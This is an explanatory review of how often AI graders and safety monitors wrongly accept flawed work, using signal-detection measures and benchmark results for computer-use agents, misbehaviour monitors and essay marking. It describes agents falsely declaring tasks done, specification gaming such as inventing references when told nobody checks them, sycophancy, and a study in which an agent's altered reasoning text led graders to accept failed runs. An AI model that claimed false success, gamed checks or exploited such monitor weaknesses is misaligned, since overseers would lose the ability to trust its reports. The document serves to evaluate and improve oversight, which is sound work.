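# Leniency in AI graders and monitors, and the base rates they meet in deployment

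## How are the errors of AI graders and monitors counted?

An AI grader is a model that decides whether another model's output is acceptable. The output may be an answer, a program, or the full record of a run by an agent, which is a model that acts over many steps, for instance by operating a computer. Researchers also call graders "LLM judges" (LLM means large language model) or "verifiers". A monitor reads a system's outputs or actions and flags suspected misbehaviour, such as code that secretly opens a security hole. Some monitors are language models, and others are small statistical classifiers. People use graders and monitors because models produce work faster than people can check it. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) needed roughly 800 hours of human labour to get trustworthy verdicts on 1,019 computer-use runs.

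Many verdicts end up in benchmark scores. In *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a personal computer, a grader reads the entire run once for each item on the task's checklist, and the weighted share of items passed becomes the score. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, mostly uses ordinary code to inspect the files and settings that the agent leaves behind, and graders supply only 11.53% of the total score. Other verdicts are used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. If a grader supplies the reward and passes a failed run, training strengthens the behaviour that led to the failure. Sun and colleagues point out that stray errors average out in a benchmark score but not in training, which uses each label on its own.

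A flag can also send an output to a person. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a small classifier for detecting "false successes", runs in which the agent declares the task done although it failed. Reviewers who checked the 10% of runs that the classifier ranked as most suspicious found 72% of all the false successes, and half of the runs they checked were false alarms. The two figures differ because the first is a share of all false successes and the second is a share of the flagged runs.

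### The four outcomes

Call an output flawed if the evaluator ought to reject or flag it, and sound otherwise. A yes/no verdict then has four possible outcomes.

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects or flags |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed output** | miss | catch |
| **Sound output** | correct acceptance | false alarm |

Three of the basic measures are calculated within a row. The catch rate is the share of flawed outputs that the evaluator rejects or flags, and the miss rate is the share that it lets through, so the two add up to one. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it wrongly rejects or flags. An evaluator is lenient when its miss rate is higher than its false alarm rate. Precision is calculated within a column and is the share of rejected or flagged outputs that are flawed. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of outputs in a given set or stream that are flawed,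 and accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right.

Researchers often want a single number with which to rank graders. A popular choice is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate:

F1 = 2 × catches / (2 × catches + false alarms + misses)

That formula leaves out correct acceptances. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, consider it unsuitable for comparing how often different models misbehave for this reason. They build their alternative on Youden's J, which is the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. J is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that flags flawed and sound outputs equally often. For everyday use they recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of sound outputs accepted. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks graders in the same order as J but on a more familiar scale. J is also the fraction of a true difference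 between models that a grader measures on average. If two models truly differ by 10 percentage points in how often they produce flawed outputs, a grader with a J of 0.5 will on average measure a difference of 5 points.

All of these measures need outputs whose true status is known. A calibration set is a collection of outputs with trusted human labels, which researchers use to measure an evaluator's error rates. A balanced benchmark is a test set in which flawed and sound cases are about equally common. For example, *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,505 instances of misbehaviour with a benign response to the same request.

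Because the catch rate and the false alarm rate are each calculated from one row of the table, changing the mix of flawed and sound cases does not by itself alter them. They do change with the difficulty of the cases, so a catch rate depends on both the grader and the kind of flaw. For example, Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model, caught 79.2% of the failed runs in Sun and colleagues' full set but only 42.1% in a subset of hard cases, mostly runs on which the human annotators had disagreed.

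### Two meanings of "positive"

The names of the four outcomes depend on which class is called "positive", and the literatures on grading and monitoring usually choose opposite classes. In a grading paper, the question tends to be whether the answer is correct, so the acceptable output is positive. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) both use this convention. In a monitoring paper, the question is whether something bad happened, so misbehaviour is positive, as it is for Yang and colleagues. "False positive rate" therefore means the miss rate under the grading convention and the false alarm rate under the monitoring convention, while "false negative rate" means the reverse.

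| Quantity | Name when sound is positive | Name when flawed is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | true negative rate, specificity | true positive rate, sensitivity, recall |
| Miss rate | false positive rate | false negative rate |
| False alarm rate | false negative rate | false positive rate |
| Precision of the flags | negative predictive value | precision |

A "false positive rate" of 40% can mean that an evaluator is too soft or too harsh, depending on which class is positive. Sun and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using the terms "success recall" and "fail recall", the second being the catch rate. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) departs from the usual convention for graders by treating rejection as the positive verdict. Swapping the positive and negative labels leaves J unchanged but changes precision and F1, sometimes drastically. From here on, the flawed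 output is the positive case unless otherwise noted.

### A grader with 91% accuracy

Suppose a grader reads 1,000 outputs, of which 75 are flawed. It catches 25% of the flawed outputs and wrongly rejects 4% of the sound ones, which are close to the rates Jain and colleagues measured. On average, it catches about 19 flawed outputs and misses about 56. It rejects 37 of the 925 sound outputs and accepts the other 888.

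Its accuracy is (18.75 + 888)/1,000, or about 91%, which is unimpressive compared with the accuracy of a grader that accepts everything.

| Measure | The grader | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.7% | 92.5% |
| F1 with sound as positive | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| F1 with flawed as positive | 0.29 | 0 |
| Youden's J | 0.21 | 0 |

The grader does worse than no grader on accuracy, and on F1 with sound as the positive class. Sound outputs outnumber flawed ones by twelve to one, so they dominate both measures, and the 37 false alarms lower the scores more than the 19 catches raise them. With flawed as the positive class, F1 falls from 0.95 to 0.29 on the same verdicts. Precision and F1 also change with the base rate. J is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21 under either labelling, so a true gap of 10 points between two models would shrink to about 2 in this grader's verdicts.

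Accuracy can also mislead when failures are common, because a rule that rejects every run then scores well. About 70% of the runs in the hard subset of *OSReward* are failures, so that rule would be about 70% accurate there. The best of the 27 graders that Sun and colleagues tested reached 69.7% on the same subset.

The choice of measure can decide which grader a team adopts. Collot and colleagues compare two graders on a set in which 8.3% of responses break a safety policy. The first catches 76% of violations with a false alarm rate of 15%, and the second catches 57% with a false alarm rate of 8%. Accuracy and F1 both favour the second, while J favours the first, by 0.61 to 0.49. They call the first grader the right choice, and they have a good argument for their purpose, which is comparing violation rates between models. The first grader is less clearly the right choice for a team that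 must read every flag. This is because J gives a percentage point of catch rate the same weight as a percentage point of false alarm rate, and when violations are rare, a point of false alarm rate represents many more outputs.

### Poor discrimination or a lenient threshold

A grader can have a high miss rate because it has trouble telling flawed work from sound work, or because it tells them apart fairly well but rejects work only when the signs of a flaw are very strong. Signal detection theory separates these two causes.

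Suppose the grader forms some degree of suspicion about each output, whether or not it prints a number. Its suspicion of sound outputs varies around a low average and its suspicion of flawed outputs around a higher one, which gives two overlapping humps. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is d′ (read "d-prime"), and it measures discrimination. The threshold is the level of suspicion above which the grader rejects. Its position relative to the midpoint between the humps is the criterion, c. If both humps are normal curves of equal width, the two error rates determine both numbers:

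d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means the threshold is shifted toward acceptance, and under these assumptions c is positive exactly when the miss rate exceeds the false alarm rate. Leniency therefore depends only on the threshold, while the miss rate also depends on discrimination.

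For the grader in the example, d′ is about 1.1 and c about 1.2. With its threshold at the midpoint, it would miss roughly 30% of the flawed outputs instead of 75%, but it would wrongly reject roughly 30% of the sound ones instead of 4%, raising the number of false alarms from 37 to about 270. So the grader's threshold is far toward acceptance, and its discrimination is also weak enough that moving the threshold alone would add many false alarms. Weak discrimination alone could not have produced the 75% miss rate, because a grader with no discrimination and a neutral threshold would miss only half of the flawed outputs.

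Results from real graders show that the miss rate can be a misleading guide to ability. In Sun and colleagues' full set, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, have nearly the same accuracy, 85.9% and 85.2%. Kimi-K2.5 misses 20.8% of failed runs and wrongly rejects 4.5% of successful ones, while GPT-5.4-mini misses 12.8% and wrongly rejects 17.5%. From these rates, the formulas give a d′ of about 2.5 for Kimi-K2.5 and about 2.1 for GPT-5.4-mini, so Kimi-K2.5 separates failure from success better even though it misses more failures. If the normal curves are a fair description, Kimi-K2.5 would make each kind of error about 10% of the time with a neutral threshold.

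The distinction matters because, according to Chen and colleagues, weak discrimination calls for a more capable model, while a misplaced threshold calls for recalibration. In their experiment, the threshold moved toward rejection. Five models checked an assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The experiment varied how elaborate an account the assistant gave of its own checking, and whether each review was labeled with the restaurant's name. Without the labels, the false alarm rate rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the most elaborate one, and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Yet d′ did not fall (it was 2.4 with no account and 2.7 with the most elaborate one). The exact values of d′ are somewhat uncertain, because the models caught at least 99% of the planted errors throughout and the estimates therefore depend on a handful of misses. But accuracy clearly fell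 because the models rejected more recommendations that were sound.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, found a shift the other way. They asked three models to check step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, sometimes after the model had already audited and repaired a solution to a different problem. The earlier audit and repair lowered the false alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points, compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, in all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording. On its own, this drop could be mistaken for an improvement in the checker, so they ran the same conditions on 929 flawed solutions as well. Compared with no earlier exchange, the criterion (c) moved toward acceptance in all 15 combinations, and in 13 the shift survived a correction for multiple tests. No change in d′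 survived the correction. However, the test was only half as sensitive to changes in d′ as to changes in c, and most of the estimated changes in d′ were slightly positive, so a small gain in discrimination remains possible.

They warn of another clash of vocabulary. Detection theorists call a high threshold "conservative" because the observer needs strong evidence before reporting a signal. When the signal is a flaw, a grader that is conservative in this sense is lenient.

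A setting that seems to control only the threshold can also change discrimination. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, on three models over 168,000 trials of factual questions. Raising the temperature both shifted the threshold and improved discrimination.

### What an acceptance rate can show

A grader that accepts 94% of what it reads may look lenient, but the acceptance rate mixes the quality of the work with the errors of the grader. Lee and colleagues write out the relation, which in the terms above is:

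share accepted = (1 − base rate) × (1 − false alarm rate) + base rate × miss rate

The grader in the worked example accepts 94.4% of outputs. A grader that made no errors would also accept 94.4% if 5.6% of the outputs it graded were flawed.

A lenient grader can accept fewer outputs than are sound. Lee and colleagues use the example of a grader with a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 10%. If 90% of the outputs are sound, this grader accepts 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84%. It wrongly rejects 9% of all outputs and wrongly accepts 3%, because there are nine times as many sound outputs as flawed ones. At these error rates, the acceptance rate overstates the share of sound work when that share is below 75% and understates it when it is above. To find out whether a grader is lenient, somebody has to check samples of both the outputs it accepted and those it rejected.

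## How often do they let flawed outputs through?

The first estimates of grader leniency came from models that are now obsolete. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had language models mark short answers to 400 trivia questions against reference answers. They estimated a "leniency bias" by assuming that a grader judges some share of the answers correctly and accepts a fixed fraction of the rest, whatever their quality. An unbiased grader would accept half of the rest. The estimated fraction was 69% for GPT-4 Turbo, 90% for Llama 3 70B and 99% for Llama 2 70B, but only 19% for JudgeLM 7B, a small model built for grading. For GPT-4 Turbo, the estimates imply that it accepts about 9% of wrong answers and rejects about 4% of right ones. The graders that agreed best with people still tended to wrongly reject more answers than they wrongly accepted, which can happen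 when most of the answers are right.

### Feedback on student programs

Jain and colleagues tested graders on a task with no reference answer. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. The same fourteen models then graded every piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Their counts add up to 5,973 pieces of feedback, of which 453 were invalid, a base rate of about 7.5%. Of the invalid pieces, 362 made an incorrect suggestion and 91 referred to code that was not in the student's program.

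The graders typically let through more than 75% of the invalid feedback, and most of them wrongly rejected less than 4% of the valid feedback.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was a partial exception. It caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of the fourteen graders, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share. Its higher catch rate seems to come mostly from a lower threshold for rejecting feedback. Its d′ was about 1.1, the same as for the earlier example of a grader with a catch rate of 25% and a false alarm rate of 4%. The comparison is rough, because 25% and 4% are limits that most of the graders stayed under and not any one grader's rates, but it gives little reason to think that Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better at telling good feedback from bad. It was still lenient, with a miss rate of 46.5% and a false alarm rate of 16.2%.

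Some of the false alarms may reflect the human labels, which were fairly generous. The experts counted suggestions about code quality and redundant explanations as valid, and these make up 900 of the 5,520 valid pieces of feedback. A grader with a narrower definition of useful feedback would reject some of them and score worse. The misses are harder to explain this way, because a suggestion that is wrong or concerns nonexistent code is invalid by any reasonable standard.

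The graders were lenient on average, overestimating how much of the feedback was valid, but the largest single error was an underestimate. The experts accepted 92.8% of the feedback that Qwen Coder Plus wrote, while the graders' estimates for it ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. Part of that spread may come from poor formatting, because 9.7% of the verdicts had no usable label. General popularity was not a reliable guide to a grader's quality, since some models that rank high in head-to-head votes by human users had low catch rates.

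All of this evidence comes from a single task, and the graders date from 2025 or earlier. Jain and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to other fields.

### Runs by computer-use agents

Sun and colleagues tested newer graders on runs by agents built on four families of models (Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen). The agents carried out tasks on websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows. Three annotators independently labelled each run as a success or a failure. All three agreed on 75% of the runs, and two senior reviewers settled the rest together. The final set of 1,019 runs had 579 failures and 440 successes.

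A run counted as a failure if the agent gave an answer it had not obtained or checked through the computer, even if the answer was correct. The graders' instructions included this rule. Each of the 27 graders saw the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions, but could not use tools to check the result.

Twenty-three of the 27 graders were lenient. The miss rate averaged 23% across all the graders, and the false alarm rate 7%. The table shows a selection, including three of the four strict graders. The "hard" runs are a subset of 284.

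| Grader | Miss rate, all runs | False alarm rate, all runs | Miss rate, hard runs | False alarm rate, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.2% | 8.2% | 32.3% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 2.5% | 54.5% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.0% | 4.5% | 69.2% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 3.2% | 82.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 0.2% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
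| GPT-5 | 12.1% | 13.2% | 35.4% | 57.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 19.1% | 35.4% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.8% | 27.0% | 22.7% | 69.8% |

The two most accurate graders, Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, lean only slightly toward acceptance. At the other end, Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open-weight model, accepts more than half of the failed runs and nearly all the successful ones. A grader can also lose accuracy by being too strict. GPT-5.2 has the lowest miss rate of the 27 graders but ranks only fifteenth in accuracy, because it rejects more than a quarter of the successful runs.

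#### Counting errors instead of rates

Sun and colleagues also sorted the graders' mistakes by kind. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and by about two to one for the strongest graders. In about two-thirds of all mistakes, the grader accepted a run that had stopped short of the goal.

They write that this was every grader's most common mistake and made up at least 48% of each one's errors. That cannot be true of all 27 graders, because GPT-5.2's error rates imply about 119 wrong rejections and only 45 wrong acceptances of any kind. Across all 27, the error rates also imply a ratio closer to 4.5 to one than three to one. The figures may describe only the seven representative graders in their chart of the mistakes.

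This kind of ratio also depends heavily on the share of flawed cases. GPT-5.5 made about 71 wrong acceptances and 36 wrong rejections, a ratio of two to one, on a set where 57% of the runs were failures. If it kept the same two error rates on 1,019 runs of which only 7.5% were failures, the share of flawed items in the student feedback, it would make about 9 wrong acceptances and 77 wrong rejections. An observer who counted errors would call the grader lenient in the first setting and harsh in the second, even though its error rates were the same in both. Comparing the miss rate with the false alarm rate is therefore the safer way to test whether a grader leans toward accepting or rejecting.

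#### Hard cases

On the hard runs, the average miss rate rises to 59% and the average false alarm rate to 22%, so the gap between them grows from 16 percentage points to 37. The hard runs mostly strengthen a grader's existing bias toward accepting or rejecting, and they don't push every grader toward acceptance. GPT-5, which was nearly balanced on the full set, rejects 57% of the hard successes, and GPT-5.2 rejects 70%.

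The results again show that a miss rate alone is a poor measure of ability. GPT-4o misses 83% of the hard failures and GPT-5 misses 35%, yet both have a Youden's J of 0.08, barely better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misses more than GPT-5, at 55%, but has a higher J of 0.36.

When choosing the hard runs, Sun and colleagues favoured failures whose records read like those of completed tasks, which raises the miss rate, and successes that the agent had reached by a roundabout route, which raises the false alarm rate. Neither figure therefore estimates how a grader would do on ordinary work. The hard runs are best read as a warning about one kind of failure, in which an unfinished run looks finished.

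#### Other benchmarks, and ratings of quality

To check whether the leniency came from one data set's labels, Sun and colleagues ran eight graders on OSWorld, an older benchmark of desktop tasks in which ordinary code decides whether each run succeeded. In 88% of the cases where grader and code disagreed, the grader accepted a run that the code rejected. Most runs had succeeded, so a surplus of failed runs cannot explain the result. Faulty code might explain some of it, because a grader that rightly accepts a run is counted as wrong when the code has wrongly rejected it.

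The grader and the code disagreed most often on long runs and in applications whose results are hard to verify. Agreement fell from 76% on shorter runs to 57% on runs of more than 16 steps, while wrong acceptances rose from 20% to 37%, apparently as a share of all runs rather than just failed ones. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the grader's evidence, since five final screenshots cannot confirm everything that a long task required.

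The graders were still somewhat lenient when they rated how well a successful run had gone. One rating covered whether the agent had done anything outside the task, such as accidentally putting an item in a shopping cart. The annotators gave 380 runs the top rating and 59 a lower one, but the graders tended to give the top rating almost regardless of the run. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 58.7% on a measure that averages the share of correct ratings at each level. Always giving the same rating would score 50%.

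### Monitors for misbehaviour

By contrast, many monitors in Yang and colleagues' benchmark raise false alarms more often than they miss misbehaviour.

The benchmark's 3,010 paired cases cover three types of misbehaviour:

- **Safety and permission violations** (1,172 cases) include help with harmful requests and code with security holes.
- **Sycophancy and bias** (962 cases) covers answers bent by a hint. Yang and colleagues added a misleading cue to a question, such as a user's remark that the answer was surely D, and kept a case only if the model had been right without the cue and switched to the wrong answer with it.
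- **Specification gaming** (876 cases) means satisfying the way a task is checked while defeating its purpose. In one example, the prompt mentions that nobody will verify the references, and the model invents them.

They tested 22 monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open-source. Miss rates ran from under 10% to about 70%, and false alarm rates varied about as widely. They published a full breakdown for four of the monitors. The next table gives that breakdown for the simplest prompt, a request for a yes/no verdict. Each cell shows the miss rate, then the false alarm rate.

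| Monitor | Safety and permission violations | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% | 36% / 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% | 17% / 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% | 15% / 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% | 30% / 39% |

Three of the four monitors flag too much overall. Whether they are lenient or too strict depends more on the type of misbehaviour than on the monitor. All four are lenient toward sycophancy and bias and too strict about specification gaming. On safety violations, GPT-4o-mini is lenient and the other three are strict. DeepSeek-V3 is strict enough that it flags almost half of the benign responses.

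Some of the apparent false alarms on safety may have been correct. For the harmful requests, Yang and colleagues used a data set in which people had chosen the response they preferred from each pair. They labelled that response benign, though it may only have been the less harmful of the two. The sycophancy labels are more reliable, because in every case of misbehaviour the final answer is demonstrably wrong and the same model had answered correctly without the cue. The evidence for leniency on sycophancy is therefore stronger than the evidence for strictness on safety.

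Across the 22 monitors, the correlation between miss rate and false alarm rate was −0.54. The correlation would be strongly negative if the monitors differed only in their thresholds, since a threshold that lowers the miss rate also raises more false alarms, and positive if they differed only in ability, since better monitors make fewer errors of both kinds. The moderate negative value suggests that they differ in both respects, with thresholds having the larger effect. The line that Yang and colleagues fitted predicts a false alarm rate of about 45% for a monitor that misses 10% of misbehaviour, and about 24% for one that misses 60%. Individual monitors fall far from the line. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast kept both errors comparatively low, while the two Llama 3.1 models had the highest false alarm rates. The sample also leaves out the strongest models of the time, because the tests concentrated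 on monitors that cost less than $10 per million output tokens.

Changing the prompt mostly reduced one kind of error but increased the other. A second version required the monitor to quote evidence for any misbehaviour it reported, to be conservative, and to report nothing if the evidence was insufficient. Despite these instructions, the false alarm rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 36% to 58% while its miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, and J fell from 0.49 to 0.35. J also fell for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, but Qwen3-14B made fewer errors of both kinds. In a third version, which put a few labelled examples before the case, J changed by no more than 0.06 for three of the monitors and rose from 0.31 to 0.41 for Qwen3-14B.

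#### Training on known misbehaviour

Yang and colleagues also asked whether training could turn a small open model into a reliable monitor. They assembled 153,581 training examples of safety violations and sycophancy, which are fairly easy to produce in bulk, but none of specification gaming. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on all or parts of this set and tested it on all three types. The results for two kinds of code show the pattern, again with the miss rate first.

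| Training | Code with security holes | Specification gaming in code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% / 29% | 49% / 35% |
| Code with security holes | 0% / 3% | 86% / 6% |
| Sycophantic answers to questions | 21% / 67% | 7% / 89% |
| The whole collection | 0% / 2% | 70% / 7% |

Training the monitor on insecure code nearly eliminated both kinds of error on insecure code. On specification gaming, which was not in its training data, the miss rate rose to 86%. Training on sycophantic answers gave low miss rates almost everywhere, but only because the monitor flagged most outputs, including 89% of the honest code in the last column.

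In the last row, the trained monitor separated gaming from honest code somewhat better than before, though still poorly, and its threshold had moved far toward acceptance. Its false alarm rate fell from 35% to 7%, while J rose from 0.16 to 0.23 and d′ from about 0.4 to about 1.0. Yang and colleagues describe its 70% miss rate as a failure to generalise, and it is one for anyone who relies on the monitor to catch gaming. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, changed in the same way. Its miss rate on gaming in code rose from 43% to 78%, and its false alarm rate fell from 47% to under 1%.

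Such a monitor is dangerous in practice because it looks much improved on the kinds of misbehaviour in its training data. The monitor trained on the whole collection caught all of the insecure code. It missed 12% to 17% of the other types it was trained on, with false alarm rates of 16% to 25%. A team that tested it only on the types in its training data could easily overlook that it had become more lenient toward gaming in code.

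### Essays and examinations

AI essay graders give marks rather than verdicts, so we can judge their leniency by comparing their marks with people's. Recent studies differ on whether the AI marks are higher or lower.

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) compared the marks that staff at three British universities had given 761 psychology assignments in the normal way with marks from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models' prompts had been chosen using a fifth of the assignments. All three models gave the weakest assignments higher marks than staff had, and the strongest assignments lower marks. GPT-5.4 did this even though its prompt included an explicit instruction to counter the tendency.

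Whether a grader that compresses marks towards the middle is lenient depends on the threshold. British universities fail work below 40 and award a First from 70. If compressed marks decided who passed, the errors would tend to favour weak students, which is leniency in the sense used here. At the First threshold, the grader would tend to be too strict and deny Firsts to strong students.

Part of this pattern would probably appear with a second human marker too. Human marks are noisy, and Corsi and colleagues cite correlations between markers of 0.47 to 0.93 for comparable work. The assignments with the lowest marks therefore include some that had an unusually harsh marker, and a second marker would tend to give them higher marks. Similarly, the assignments with the highest marks include some that had an unusually generous marker, and a second marker would tend to give them lower marks. Without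 second human marks for the same assignments, one cannot tell how much of the compression is due to the models.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides the clearest case of AI graders that are harsher than people. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. On the Portuguese essays, the harshest and most generous models were 219 points apart on average. Wrongful fails at a pass mark reached 56% in the worst case, and adjusting the scores against a sample of human-marked essays cut that to 10%. On the English essays, the models were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human markers differed by about 1%.

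Correlation with human scores, the usual measure of quality, did not reveal these differences. The correlations all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, and a correlation does not change if a grader takes 100 points off every essay. The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from websites where students submit practice essays, and there is no information about who marked them. This makes any claim that a given model is harsher than people less certain, but it does not affect the 219-point difference between the models.

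Two studies tested AI graders on real examinations, and only one found leniency. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked answers that AI models had written for the qualifying examination of Poland's National Board of Appeal, and it scored them uniformly higher than the human committee did. GPT-4o and the committee largely agreed on style and language, but GPT-4o overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee had found. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that models marking Estonian school-leaving essays gave scores within the range of the human scores, and that their accuracy and consistency were comparable to those of human markers.

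The Polish result fits one finding from the British universities, where the models' marks followed linguistic features of the writing more closely than the staff's marks did. A grader swayed by good prose will be lenient toward work that is well written but wrong, as much of language models' failed work is. It may not be lenient toward a student whose ideas are better than their writing.

### Where the lean holds

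Gemini 2.5 Flash was lenient in one of these studies and strict in another. As a grader of computer-use runs, it missed 26% of failures and wrongly rejected 4.5% of successes. As a monitor, it missed 15% of misbehaviour and wrongly flagged 36% of benign responses. GPT-5-mini was also lenient as a grader of computer-use runs, missing 20% of failures and wrongly rejecting 6% of successes, but it had the lowest miss rate of the 22 monitors and one of the higher false alarm rates. The two studies used different material, labels and instructions (the monitor's prompt described it as a rigorous safety auditor), so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the reversal. Calling a model lenient is therefore not very informative without naming the task and the prompt.

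The evidence for leniency is strongest where a grader must decide whether work is correct or complete and has nothing to compare it with. Nearly all of the fourteen graders of programming feedback were lenient, as were 23 of the 27 graders of computer-use runs. But a task that looks similar can give the opposite result. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the models that checked restaurant recommendations were far more likely to reject sound ones than to pass flawed ones when the reviews had no labels. Monitors clearly lean toward accepting reasoning that a hint has distorted. For specification gaming and most safety violations, the monitors with published breakdowns mostly err toward flagging.

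The small open-weight models were the most lenient graders of computer-use runs, and the best proprietary ones came close to balance. All four strict graders came from OpenAI or Anthropic, but so did several lenient ones. Successive versions do not get steadily stricter or more lenient. On the computer-use runs, the false alarm rate was 3% for GPT-4o, 13% for GPT-5, 27% for GPT-5.2, 13% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for GPT-5.5. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on essays and found that severity shifted in every pair, by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. Teams therefore have to measure a grader's leniency again whenever the model version changes.

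## Why do they lean toward acceptance, and what reduces it?

Experiments show that three things can make a grader or monitor accept more work: an agent's favourable account of its own work, examples in the prompt that mostly end in acceptance, and a format that presents the work as the evaluator's own. Weaker evidence supports two other explanations: finding a flaw takes more skill than recognising a plausible answer, and grading instructions often let missing evidence count as a pass. No single cause can explain all the leniency, because graders stay lenient in experiments that rule out one or another of these causes.

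### The output's own account of itself

A grader that relies more on the agent's text than on the screenshots is likely to accept a failed computer-use run if the agent confidently claims success at the end.

Sun and colleagues tested this reliance by changing one part of the input at a time for a dozen of their graders.

| Change to the input | Loss of accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
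| Remove the agent's reasoning and actions | 7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove the reasoning, keep the actions | 1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Show fewer or different screenshots | under 0.5 points | 5–7% |

Rerunning the same grader on identical input, with some randomness in its word choice, changed 6% to 9% of verdicts. Changing the screenshots therefore had no more effect than this random variation.

Sun and colleagues conclude that graders are lenient because they rely on the agent's narrative, but their test supports only a weaker claim. They removed all the text but never all the screenshots, so the test does not measure how much the images matter. Accuracy also fell without the text, so the text helped the graders more than it misled them. And a change in accuracy does not show whether misses or false alarms increased.

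*Gaming the Judge* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It changed only an agent's stated reasoning, kept the screenshots and actions the same, and found that this led graders to accept many failed runs.

The misses in Sun and colleagues' hard runs fit this explanation too. Graders caught planning failures, which are visible in the agent's text, more often than they caught the agent misreading the screen or acting on it wrongly. One task required the agent to run a command that lists changed files. The command never appeared in the terminal, but the agent's narration carried more weight in the grading.

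Warning graders that the action history may wrongly claim success does not solve the problem, because their instructions already included this warning. Sun and colleagues suggest explicitly asking graders to verify completion, but they did not test this. Extra screenshots did not help either. As the number rose from one to sixteen, each grader's accuracy moved by two or three points with no trend. Sun and colleagues explain errors on long runs by saying that the last five screenshots show too little. The screenshot result is some evidence against that explanation, although an average over all runs could hide a benefit on the longest ones.

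A persuasive narrative from the agent can make graders more lenient, but they also lean toward acceptance when they never see the agent's prose. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on about 1,300 complete runs of web and desktop tasks, shown as screenshots and low-level actions without the agents' text. Scripts that inspected the final state determined whether each run had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 45% of the failures but wrongly rejected only 6% of the successes.

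### Skill at finding flaws

A grader can accept a run that merely seems plausible, but to reject one it usually has to find a specific flaw, such as a filter the agent never applied or a number the agent misread. A grader that often misses the flaw will therefore often accept by default. If this explanation is right, stronger models and longer reasoning should reduce misses.

In Andrade and colleagues' tests, stronger models missed fewer failures, partly because they told failure from success somewhat better but mostly because their threshold was less lenient. GPT-4.1 Mini missed 60% of failures, GPT-4.1 missed 36%, and GPT-5 with extended reasoning missed 22%, while their false alarm rates rose from 4% to 10% to 14%. The signal-detection formulas give a d′ (how well a model tells failure from success) of about 1.5, 1.6 and 1.9, and a criterion (how lenient its threshold is) of about 1.0,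 0.5 and 0.2.

That seems to count against the skill explanation, since a more skilled grader should have better discrimination. However, the formulas assume that suspicion varies smoothly. A grader that rejects only after finding a definite flaw, and finds few, would also have many misses and few false alarms, and the formulas would assign it a lenient threshold. Error rates alone therefore cannot distinguish a grader with a lenient threshold from one that finds few flaws. The skill explanation remains a plausible conjecture supported by a correlation.

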